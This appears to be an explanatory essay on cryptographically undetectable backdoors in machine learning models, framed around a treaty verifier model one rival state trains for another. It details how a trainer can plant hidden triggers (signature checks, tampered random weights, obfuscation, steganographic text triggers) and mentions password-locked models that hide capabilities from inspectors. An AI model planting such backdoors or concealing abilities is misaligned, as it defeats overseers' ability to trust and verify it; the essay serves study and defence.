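# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and trust between rival states

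## What it means for a state to rely on a verifier model its rival trained

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. To everyone else the model looks ordinary and accurate. The usual worry is that a business such as a bank pays another firm to train a model and cannot tell what else the firm put into it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some settings no feasible inspection can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without. States face the same problem if they want AI to help police their agreements. The evidence about what a data centre has done can include far more text and numbers than human inspectors could read. States may want a model to read it for them, but a rival may be the one that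 trains the model.

In a hypothetical example, two rival states, A and B, have agreed that neither will train an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Data centres in both states record which jobs ran, on how many chips, for how long and with how much electricity. A verifier model (a machine learning model that judges from evidence whether a state is complying with an agreement) reads these records and reports either "compliant" or "violation". State A trained the verifier model, so A is the trainer, and B, which has to decide whether to rely on it, is the receiving state.

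Most of this example is close to published plans, but the judge is invented. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. An article in War on the Rocks treats limits on computing resources as the most straightforward to verify, with monitoring based on usage logs produced by data centres.

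States normally do their own checking. In the data behind Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, the parties inspect each other directly under 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements. Following that practice, B would bring its own verifier model rather than accept one that A trained. But A has reasons to refuse, because a verifier can also be used to spy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of a secret test that probes whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so exposes a weakness. A may also have the better model. And if each state trusts only its own model, they have no agreed way to resolve a disagreement between the two. Computer chips are a discouraging precedent. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of American and Russian arms-control talks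 never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, though each was comfortable with its own.

A backdoor could hurt B in two ways. A could break the limit, make a small change to its own records, and have the model report "compliant". This is the easier fraud, since A writes those records. Or A could make B look guilty by arranging for the model, which B had accepted, to receive a slightly altered version of B's honest records and report "violation". For that, A would need some way to influence the evidence about B, such as an agent in a data centre or a treaty rule that lets each side submit material about the other.

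A state could plausibly attempt either fraud. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes governments that spend billions of dollars to subvert verification. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure among the risks of working with a rival.

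### How a model comes about

A neural network, the kind of model at issue here, is a long calculation. The record goes in as a list of numbers, the network combines them with its own adjustable numbers, called weights, and a score comes out, which the system turns into "compliant" or "violation". A large model has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from random values and repeats one small correction a great many times:

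w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t); batch t)

Here w(t) is all the weights after t steps. L measures how wrong the model's answers are on a small batch of training examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. The model consists of the weights after the last step and the layout of the calculation.

At every stage A makes choices that B cannot read off the finished file.

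| Stage | What happens | What B does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A fixes the layout of the calculation and the way a record becomes numbers | Why A chose this layout, and whether some part of it serves a second purpose |
| Starting weights | A computer draws the first value of every weight at random | Whether the draw was random or A picked the values |
| Data | A gathers example records and labels each one "compliant" or "violation" | Which records A added, dropped or labelled falsely |
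| Training steps | The correction above runs over the data, batch by batch, usually in random order | The true order, any step outside the announced recipe, and how many runs A made before keeping one |
| Final weights | A delivers the file | Whether the file came straight out of training or A edited it afterwards |

In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data and plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random starting values. The row for those values looks the least dangerous, and a negotiator would most likely skip it. Another of their constructions adds a backdoor to a finished model and needs no access to the training data.

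If the verifier were ordinary software, B could check it more or less by reading the file. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that all parties can inspect verification code "down to the byte" and prove it correct for its purpose. B can also read every byte of a trained model, but those bytes are billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and reading them does not tell B how the model will treat a record it has not yet seen.

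Earlier arms control inspectors could use physical measurements for this kind of check. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with AI models, whose weights and code emit no such signal.

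### What counts as a backdoor, and as finding one

The definitions that the rest of the subject needs come from Goldwasser and colleagues. Let Train be the honest training procedure. It produces a classifier h, which assigns to every possible input x either +1 (in the running example, "compliant") or −1 ("violation"). A backdoor consists of two procedures:

- Backdoor takes the place of Train. It produces a classifier h̃, which A hands over, and a backdoor key, which A keeps.
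- Activate takes any input x together with the key and returns an input x′ that is very close to x but gets the opposite verdict, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The change from x to x′ is the trigger, though in other designs the trigger is a special input of its own. In a data-centre record, the change could be as slight as different final digits in some of the readings. Making triggers requires a secret called the backdoor key. Neural networks in general have a more familiar weakness, adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ minutely from normal ones and get a wrong answer. An outsider can search for these, but the holder of a backdoor key can alter any record to get the verdict they want without searching.

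What B can find depends first on what it may examine. With query access, B can only feed records to the model and read the verdicts. Harack notes that AI developers generally offer outside evaluators this kind of access today. With full access, B has the training data and the complete description of the model, including every weight. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector with query access can detect it, and white-box undetectable if no efficient inspector can detect it even with full access. Both terms refer to B's access to the model, regardless of how much access A had when planting the backdoor.

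An efficient inspector is any inspection procedure whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, such as n² or n³ for a model of size n, rather than exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. This definition is generous to B because it includes methods nobody has invented yet, as long as they run in polynomial time. It excludes brute-force searches that try every possible key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is more than any government's computers could try.

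The remaining definition measures success. Give an inspector D one model and let it answer 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its distinguishing advantage is

| Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] |

that is, the gap between how often it raises the alarm at backdoored models and how often it does so at clean ones. An advantage of 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Suppose B's inspector flags 60 per cent of backdoored models and 50 per cent of clean ones. Its advantage is 0.1, and if a fair coin decided which sort of model B received, B would be right 55 per cent of the time. That is hardly a basis for accusing anyone. Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable when every efficient inspector's advantage is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power as n grows.

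The baseline in this comparison is the full range of clean models that Train might have produced, since each run draws different random numbers. B has only the model it received, with no clean version to compare it against, so it has to judge whether an honest trainer could plausibly have delivered that model.

### Why a good test score settles so little

B should start by testing the model. Suppose it collects 100,000 records whose correct verdicts it knows, keeps them from A, and finds that the model gets every one right. This is strong evidence that the model is accurate on ordinary records. With no errors in N random tests, B can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on records like those tested is below about 3/N, which here is 0.003 per cent.

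Passing B's random tests is almost no evidence of how the verifier will treat the records A chooses. If each randomly drawn record has probability p of being triggered, the chance that N tests include at least one triggered record is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly pN when pN is small. With p at one in a trillion, B's 100,000 tests have a one in ten million chance of including one. The trainer can make p far smaller by using a long key.

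Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that has an outside firm train a model to approve or refuse loans. The bank can catch a lie about overall accuracy by testing the model on held-out applications, but this will not catch odd behaviour on applications that are rare in its data. The firm could then sell customers a service that changes a few digits of their application to guarantee approval. The treaty case is worse in one respect, because a bank loses little by wrongly approving one loan in a million, whereas A may need only one false verdict, on the records of the training run that breaks the agreement.

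If honest models score high on a test, a model with an undetectable backdoor will too, so a high score is not even weak evidence that A was honest. If the backdoored model did noticeably worse, an inspector could use the score to help tell it from an honest one, and the backdoor would not meet the definition of undetectable.

### The place of AI models in current proposals

As of late 2026 no treaty uses a verifier model, and diplomacy has not come close to one. At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that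 will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The idea of an AI judge is still being discussed. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a proposal to support the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and expects it to meet political and technical obstacles.

Research on verifying AI agreements mostly treats AI as the thing to be inspected. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six layers of checks built on chips, network taps, sensors and people. None of the six uses an AI model as its judge, and the backdoors they discuss are in hardware. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, divide the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based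 verification, which they describe as differing in maturity.

Harack and colleagues give AI models a larger role. In their scheme, a specialised AI system might review text or video as part of a check, and the checking state could run its own AI systems on shared, secured hardware. They think the checking state would have somewhat less reason to trust a fully automated check than a human assessor. They also describe a model that performs poorly unless the query contains a password, which would let a state pass inspection while hiding forbidden abilities, and they doubt that automated tools alone would always catch this. B faces a similar problem, except that the hidden behaviour would be in the model doing the inspecting rather than the one being inspected.

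The closest work to B's judge is on privacy, most of it written with companies and regulators in mind. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest that a capable model could serve as the trusted third party between people who will not show each other their data. The parties agree on the model, the instructions and the permitted answers. In one of their examples, a regulator asks whether a business stores customer data unsafely and learns only YES or NO. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype in which a language model answers true-or-false questions about private files, and tried it on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The design places the auditor in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that shields a computation from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program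 ran. The prototype only emulated the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops the enclave approach further, with tamper-resistant evidence of the computation that several parties can check efficiently.

These designs would apply to the running example with little change, so their assumptions about the model matter. In Rowstron's system, the auditor is the only participant both sides trust. The analysis of cheating by the audited party concerns instructions hidden in the files, which might lead the auditor to a favourable verdict. A signed transcript of everything the auditor read is meant to deter this by keeping the hidden instructions on record. A backdoor trigger would also stay on record, but the file would look normal to B, which would have no way to recognise the trigger. In the prototype, the audited party also chooses the outside model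 and supplies the access key for it.

Shumailov and colleagues assume that an initial vetting has ensured that the model is free of known vulnerabilities and backdoors before it enters service. B can use an enclave to confirm that the agreed weights produced the verdict, but not to find out what A did to those weights beforehand. The vetting would have to establish that, and the paper offers no method for it.

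## The 2022 proofs that a trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspector

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that in some settings nobody can do the vetting that Shumailov and colleagues assume is possible. They gave two main constructions and a rougher third one in an appendix. The first puts a backdoor into any classifier and hides it from an inspector who can only query the model. The other two hide a backdoor from an inspector who has every weight and all the training data, but they work only for small networks of a special kind.

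All three proofs are conditional and use a method called reduction. Each shows how to use any efficient inspector that could find the backdoor to solve a problem that cryptographers or complexity theorists have long tried and failed to solve efficiently. If that problem is hard, no such inspector exists. Each of the three constructions depends on a different problem being hard.

### The formal definition

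The previous section introduced the honest procedure Train and the pair (Backdoor, Activate). The formal definition adds a size parameter n, roughly the length of the secret, and a limit r on how far a trigger may move a record. All the procedures must run in time polynomial in n. For every record x on which the backdoor is meant to work, the triggered record x′ must satisfy

‖x − x′‖ ≤ r.

The double bars denote a distance, such as the number of entries that differ or ordinary straight-line distance. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every distribution of training data, no efficient inspector has more than a negligible advantage in telling the output of Backdoor from that of Train.

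The words "every distribution of training data" mean that B, the receiving state in the running example, cannot protect itself by choosing the data. The words "with respect to Train" also matter to B, because they tie the honest baseline to one training recipe. A backdoored model that passes for the product of that recipe could stand out if it were presented as the product of another. If a treaty names the recipe, B at least knows what an honest model should look like.

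### A signature check beside the classifier

The first construction uses digital signatures, the technique by which a phone checks that a software update really comes from its maker. A signature scheme has three procedures:

- Gen produces two matching keys, a signing key that the owner keeps secret and a verification key that anyone may have.
- Sign takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature, a string of bits.
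- Verify takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and answers "accept" or "reject".

The scheme is secure if no efficient forger can produce a new valid message-signature pair, except with negligible probability. This must hold even if the forger knows the verification key and has obtained valid signatures on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption. If they did not exist, most of the encryption in use today would fail too.

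Goldwasser and colleagues first illustrate the idea with a simple checksum. They divide the entries of a record into n groups and give the model a secret pattern of n bits. If the groups' checksums match the pattern, a hidden part of the network sets the verdict. An ordinary record matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible for n = 2,048, but the trainer can make any record match by changing at most one entry in each group. However, anyone who reads the network will find the pattern and can use it too. A large enough collection of triggered records also reveals the pattern.

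A signature check removes this second weakness. Treat each record as having three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a block σ of low-value entries, such as the final digits of meter readings. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify accepts σ as a signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key, and whoever holds it can set the verdict by choosing y. The trigger changes at most n + 1 entries, where n is now the length of a signature. Common signatures are about 512 bits long, and the logs of a large data centre contain far more final digits than that.

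The proof of black-box undetectability is short. The classifiers h̃ and h disagree only on records that carry a valid signature, so B would have to forge a signature to submit a record that reveals a difference. B therefore gets the same answers from h̃ as it would from h, whatever queries it chooses. The two models have the same accuracy for the same reason.

This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggers does not help an outsider make new ones. The formal definition compares an outsider who has only the model with one who can also ask the trainer for triggered versions of as many records as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second outsider's chance of finding a new pair of nearby records with opposite verdicts is at most negligibly better than the first's. Handing back a record that the trainer already triggered does not count. The definition has to be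 a comparison because an outsider might find ordinary adversarial examples without help.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by noting that the outsider could generate its own pair of keys, put its own verification key into the model and produce as many triggered records as it wanted. Since it could make such examples itself, the trainer's examples give it nothing new unless they help it forge signatures. This is useful to A, the trainer in the running example, because B could not use the backdoor on its own records even if it got hold of a thousand of A's triggered records.

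### What the weights give away

If A delivers the weights, B has a much better chance of finding this backdoor, because the verification procedure must be somewhere in the network and honest training would not put one there. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes of a lecture by a co-author of the 2022 paper, stresses that this backdoor is not white-box undetectable, since an inspector can look directly at the embedded circuit.

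Goldwasser and colleagues made little attempt to hide the circuit in their 2022 paper, but they showed that one signature scheme fits into four network layers, so a deep network would need no extra depth to hold it. They expected the result to look fairly natural but could not prove that it was hidden. They also considered obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its inner workings become unreadable, and judged that the usual guarantee is too weak to give white-box undetectability by itself. Later work has returned to obfuscation.

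B cannot find a record that triggers the backdoor even if it can see the circuit, because knowing the verification key, which is made to be public, does not help anyone to sign. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient procedure, even with the complete description of h̃, can find a single input on which h̃ and h differ. In a dispute, B could refuse the model and show other governments the circuit, but it could not demonstrate one false verdict unless it had caught A using the backdoor. A might reply that the circuit is a watermark, a hidden mark by which a developer proves ownership of a model. That reply would not be absurd, because researchers have proposed using backdoors for this purpose.

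### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction leaves no circuit to find. It applies to a method called Random Fourier Features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap way to learn complicated classifications. The classifier is

h(x) = sgn( w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m · x + b_m)) ).

Here x is a record of d numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gᵢ · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The m cosines are the "features", and sgn turns their weighted total into +1 or −1. The method takes little compute because training adjusts only the weights wᵢ and leaves the gᵢ and bᵢ at their random starting values.

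A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. For one secret vector k, the backdoor key, every product gᵢ · k falls extremely close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. To trigger the backdoor, A adds k to the record. The effect on each feature follows from school trigonometry:

cos(2π(gᵢ · (x + k) + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) + 2π gᵢ · k).

If gᵢ · k = j + ½ for a whole number j, the extra angle is 2πj + π, or j full turns plus half a turn. Full turns leave a cosine unchanged and half a turn reverses its sign, so the new feature is −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)). Every feature changes sign in this way while the trained weights stay the same, so the weighted sum changes sign and the classification flips.

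In a toy example, the record is x = (0.5, 0.2, 1.0) and the key is k = (2, 0, 3). One feature has g₁ = (0.8, −1.1, 0.3) and b₁ = 0.6.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product with the key | 0.8 · 2 + 0.3 · 3 | 2.5, a half-integer |
| Before the trigger | g₁ · x + b₁ = 0.48 + 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Feature before | cos(2π · 1.08) | 0.876 |
| After the trigger | 1.08 + 2.5 | 3.58 |
| Feature after | cos(2π · 3.58) | −0.876 |

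A second feature has g₂ = (−0.5, 0.7, 1.5) and b₂ = 0.25. The product of g₂ and the key is 3.5, and the trigger changes the feature's value from −0.637 to 0.637. If training has set the weights to w₁ = −0.8 and w₂ = 0.6, the total is −1.08 before the trigger, which means "violation", and +1.08 afterwards, which means "compliant".

In the actual construction, the products are very close to half-integers but not exactly equal to them, so the total after the trigger is only approximately the negative of the original. A record whose total was almost zero could then fail to flip. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training keeps every total at least a small distance from zero, and they make the errors smaller than that distance.

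### Why B cannot see the pattern

If B knew k, it could expose the backdoor in seconds by computing the products gᵢ · k and noticing that they cluster at half-integers. Geometrically, the vectors gᵢ lie in thin parallel layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only from the right direction, and a high-dimensional space has too many directions for B to try them all. From nearly every other direction, the vectors look like the round cloud that honestly generated random numbers form.

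The formal version of this difficulty is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d random numbers from the bell curve. Either every z is an independent random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ(y · s) + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a fixed number of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The task is to decide which of the two cases holds. The pancakes are what remains of the second case after restricting attention to vectors y whose z lies near ½. For these, γ(y · s) is close to a half-integer, and the key is k = γs.

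The reduction takes a batch of vectors that are either honest or pancakes, uses them as the gᵢ, and trains the weights wᵢ in the normal way. The result is exactly an honest model if the vectors are honest, and exactly a backdoored one if they are pancakes. An inspector that could tell the models apart could therefore tell the vectors apart, which would solve CLWE. A wider network gives B more vectors to study but does not help it detect a backdoor. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) notes that the pancake problem stays intractable however many samples the solver has.

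Goldwasser and colleagues show that the trigger can be confined to a small part of the record. They hide a smaller instance of the problem among the d entries, so that k is zero in all but d^ε places, for any fixed ε above 0. With d = 10,000 and ε = ½, the trigger changes 100 entries. But B then faces a problem of dimension 100 instead of 10,000, so narrowing the trigger makes the backdoor easier to find. The altered entries move by about 2 each, while the random numbers in g are typically about 1. That is a coarser change than a few final digits, and B might notice it in a log whose normal values it knows well. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* summarises later hardness results that allow a much smaller γ, and so in principle a much shorter key, but they need a stronger assumption.

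Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) have also built the construction on a small scale, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They found no difference between backdoored and clean models with standard statistical tests, though they caution that models this small have no demonstrated cryptographic security. Their tests show that the mechanism works, but whether a determined inspector would fail depends on the hardness of CLWE, which no experiment of this sort can establish.

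### A proof of honest training does not help

In this second construction, A cheats only in drawing the random numbers gᵢ and otherwise follows the agreed procedure. B might insist on a cryptographic proof that A carried out the computation correctly, and A could supply a valid one. The proof would show that the weights wᵢ follow from the data and the gᵢ by the agreed steps, but it would not show where the gᵢ came from.

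It also doesn't help if A publishes the random numbers, because B already has them as part of the model and the theorem covers an inspector who sees them. B needs assurance about how A produced them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a few ways to get it, including a joint coin-flipping protocol in which no single party can choose the outcome.

Governments have faced a similar problem with Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator in an official American cryptographic standard. In 2007 two researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable, and the Snowden revelations later deepened the suspicion that someone had. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the case as a forerunner of their work. It gives states good reason to ask who generated the random numbers used in a rival's model.

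The same argument undermines certificates of robustness. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples, and a trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to that method. The backdoored model then has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient procedure can distinguish it from an honestly trained one. Any efficient test that approves the honest models must therefore approve the backdoored ones almost as often. So B cannot solve the problem by requiring a model that small input changes do not affect and then testing for that property.

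### How firm the lattice assumption is

The assumption that CLWE is hard is about as well supported as cryptographic assumptions of this kind get. The support comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding even approximately the shortest step between two points in a lattice appears to be very difficult, and much of the cryptography meant to survive quantum computers depends on that difficulty. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for such problems on every lattice. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) added a reduction that needs no quantum computer.

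AI systems have recently begun to find new attacks on lattice cryptography. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptography faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no improved attack on the mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and that some of the other findings strengthen the theory behind those systems. The hardness of CLWE rests on general lattices, with no special structure, so the backdoor result stands for now.

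If somebody found an efficient attack on CLWE, B could go back to a model it had accepted years earlier and search the stored weights for a key. A would have to consider that risk, as well as the possibility that B's intelligence services secretly had such an attack already.

### The ReLU variant and its weaker guarantee

The appendix construction replaces the cosines with ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. ReLUs are common in modern networks, though this network is still very simple. It computes ReLU(gᵢ · x) for m random vectors gᵢ, averages the results and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. Again, the trainer tampers only with the random vectors.

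This time the vectors vary slightly more than they should along one secret direction ν, which involves only a few of the d entries. Adding a multiple of ν to a record spreads out the values gᵢ · x. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the wider spread raises the average past the threshold. The backdoor can only change an output from −1 to +1. In the running example, that changes "violation" to "compliant", which is all A needs to hide its own cheating.

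Finding the secret direction is a version of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The inspector must decide whether a set of random vectors has the same variance in every direction or extra variance θ along a hidden sparse direction. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a network of n people where a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then secretly choose a group and make all its members acquainted, forming a clique. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether such a clique has been added if it is much smaller than √n.

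Among 10,000 people, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 20 members. Checking every possible group would reveal a planted clique of 50, but there are far too many groups to check. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method for cliques much smaller than √n, where n is the number of people, and that several restricted families of algorithms provably fail.

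The formal definition of undetectability requires an algorithm's distinguishing advantage to be negligible, but neither the planted clique conjecture nor the sparse PCA assumption guarantees this as stated in two 2026 papers. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) states the conjecture with a limit of one third on the advantage. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) states the sparse PCA assumption with an advantage that tends to zero as the dimension grows. An advantage that shrinks like 1/n, or even like 1/log n, tends to zero without being negligible.

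A crude test shows that the gap is real. Suppose B adds up the squares of all the numbers in the vectors gᵢ. The extra variance θ raises the expected total, by θ/√2 standard deviations if the network has as many features as inputs. This gives B an advantage of about 0.03 at θ = 0.1 and about 0.28 at θ = 1, whatever the size of the network. The advantage therefore tends to zero only if A makes θ smaller as the network grows, and a smaller θ requires a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues allow θ to stay constant, so their appendix result holds only in a looser sense than their own definition requires. They present it as an illustration and did not try to optimise it.

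An advantage of 0.28 on one model would still not justify an accusation. It could matter if A delivered a new model every year, because B could combine the evidence from each. With θ = 1 and ten independently trained models, either all clean or all backdoored, the same test would have an advantage of about 0.7. Repeated deliveries would not help B in this way against the Fourier construction, where the advantage on each model is negligible.

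### Comparing the constructions

| | Signature check | Random Fourier Features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector it defeats | One who can only query the model | One who also has all weights and training data | The same, but a small advantage may remain |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | CLWE is hard, which follows from the hardness of lattice problems | Sparse PCA is hard, which rests on the planted clique conjecture |
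| Models covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer of random cosine features | One hidden layer of random ReLU features |
| What A tampers with | The finished model | The random numbers | The random numbers |
| Can an outsider reuse an observed trigger? | No | Yes, it is the key itself | Yes, it reveals the secret direction |

The last row affects how A could use a backdoor. In the Fourier construction, the trigger is the same vector k for every record. If B obtains both the original and A's altered version of one record, it can subtract the original from the altered version to get k, the key to the backdoor. B might get both versions if it had an independent source for the same readings, such as its own power meter at the site. It could then change any verdict it liked, including verdicts on its own records.

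B would also have proof that A cheated. In an honest model, a given gᵢ · k has about a 2 per cent chance of lying within 0.01 of a half-integer. If all 1,000 products did, no government could call it coincidence, and anyone with the weights could repeat the calculation. B might not need the original record. Collins and colleagues point out that repeatedly applying the same shift to different inputs could leave a recognisable pattern in the logs, although the model itself looks clean. A would therefore do best to save such a backdoor for a single important occasion.

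A backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable would protect A from this risk. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one can exist in a natural training procedure.

### The authors' conclusion about delegated training

B will probably be offered a deep network in which training has changed every weight, along with its full description. None of the three constructions quite matches this model. One uses a signature check, which B could find by reading the weights. The other two have white-box proofs, but these concern networks with a single hidden layer that stays random. Goldwasser and colleagues call this work a proof of concept, since trainers normally go on to adjust the random starting values. In later papers, researchers examine how far the proofs extend to deeper networks.

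"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" nevertheless describes its findings as "decisive negative results" for the current ways of holding an outside trainer to account, and advises anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party to assume that it may contain a backdoor. It proposes looking for ways to make such a model safe without first detecting a backdoor. If the customer specifies the whole procedure and the trainer only supplies computing power, proofs of correct computation together with trustworthy random numbers could in principle solve the problem. If the trainer also supplies the expertise, and so decides how to build the model, the paper considers the problem considerably harder and leaves it to future work. A state that accepts its rival's verifier model because the rival is better at making them faces this harder problem.

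## How far the proofs reach models used in practice

How much the proofs cover depends first on what A lets B see. If A keeps the weights and only answers queries, the 2022 signature construction works for a model of any design, as long as its inputs have room for a signature. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a version for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), with the signed message in the least significant bits of the image. Like the original, it is undetectable only to an inspector without the weights.

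B should therefore insist on the weights. Once it has them, the proof's relevance depends on the honest baseline, meaning the clean models that the theorem compares with backdoored ones. A backdoored model that passes for an unusual kind of clean model is no threat to B if B can refuse all models of that kind. The 2022 white-box proofs used networks with a single random hidden layer, which nobody would offer as a treaty verifier. Four later papers cover more realistic models, and each needed a new baseline.

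### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general result, which applies to deep networks whatever the training method. The result relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient inspector can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

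A backdoored network and a clean one differ on triggered inputs, so this guarantee does not apply to them directly. Kalavasis and colleagues bridge the gap with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a string twice as long that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. The argument has two steps:

1. Add to the clean network a check that passes only if part of the input is a seed for some stored string, and make that string truly random. With 128-bit seeds, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed fits is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The check almost certainly never passes. The network then computes exactly what it did before, and obfuscation hides the addition.
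2. Replace the random string with the generator's output on a secret seed. No efficient inspector can notice the replacement, but A knows the seed and can now pass the check.

To distinguish the backdoored network from the clean one, an inspector would have to notice one of these two changes. Adding a signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable. The 2022 paper had left open whether a backdoor could be both undetectable and non-replicable under natural training procedures.

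It is doubtful that this procedure is natural. The honest trainer must also turn the finished network into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscate the circuit and turn it back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have good reason to obfuscate, because weights can reveal trade secrets and training data. A state has that motive too, but the procedure would take prohibitive resources. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* calls constructions of this type far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own purely theoretical. B could also easily recognise a network translated from a circuit. If the treaty requires the network as it came out of training, this theorem no longer applies.

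The paper extends the method to language models. Text has no low-value digits to hold a trigger, so the extension assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. A's choice of words in its own report could then trigger the backdoor in a verifier that reads written reports. The model would still need to be obfuscated.

### Pre-trained classifiers with added noise

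In May 2026 Choudhary and colleagues took the sparse PCA idea from the 2022 appendix and applied it to image classifiers that somebody had already trained. They change only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where each unit takes a weighted sum of everything the previous layer puts out. Let w be the list of weights leading into one such unit. The two versions of that list are

clean baseline: w + η  
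backdoored: w + η + ξs

where η is random noise in every entry, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random number drawn separately for each unit. An inspector who subtracts w is left with either pure noise or noise that varies slightly more along a hidden sparse direction. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, so B would gain nothing from having the original weights.

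Choudhary and colleagues tested three network designs on three sets of images, giving nine configurations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of the time. The rate was lower elsewhere, falling to 60.8 per cent for one network on road signs. In their abstract, they report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.5 to 8 percentage points, but across all nine configurations the loss ranged from 0.2 to 9.1 points.

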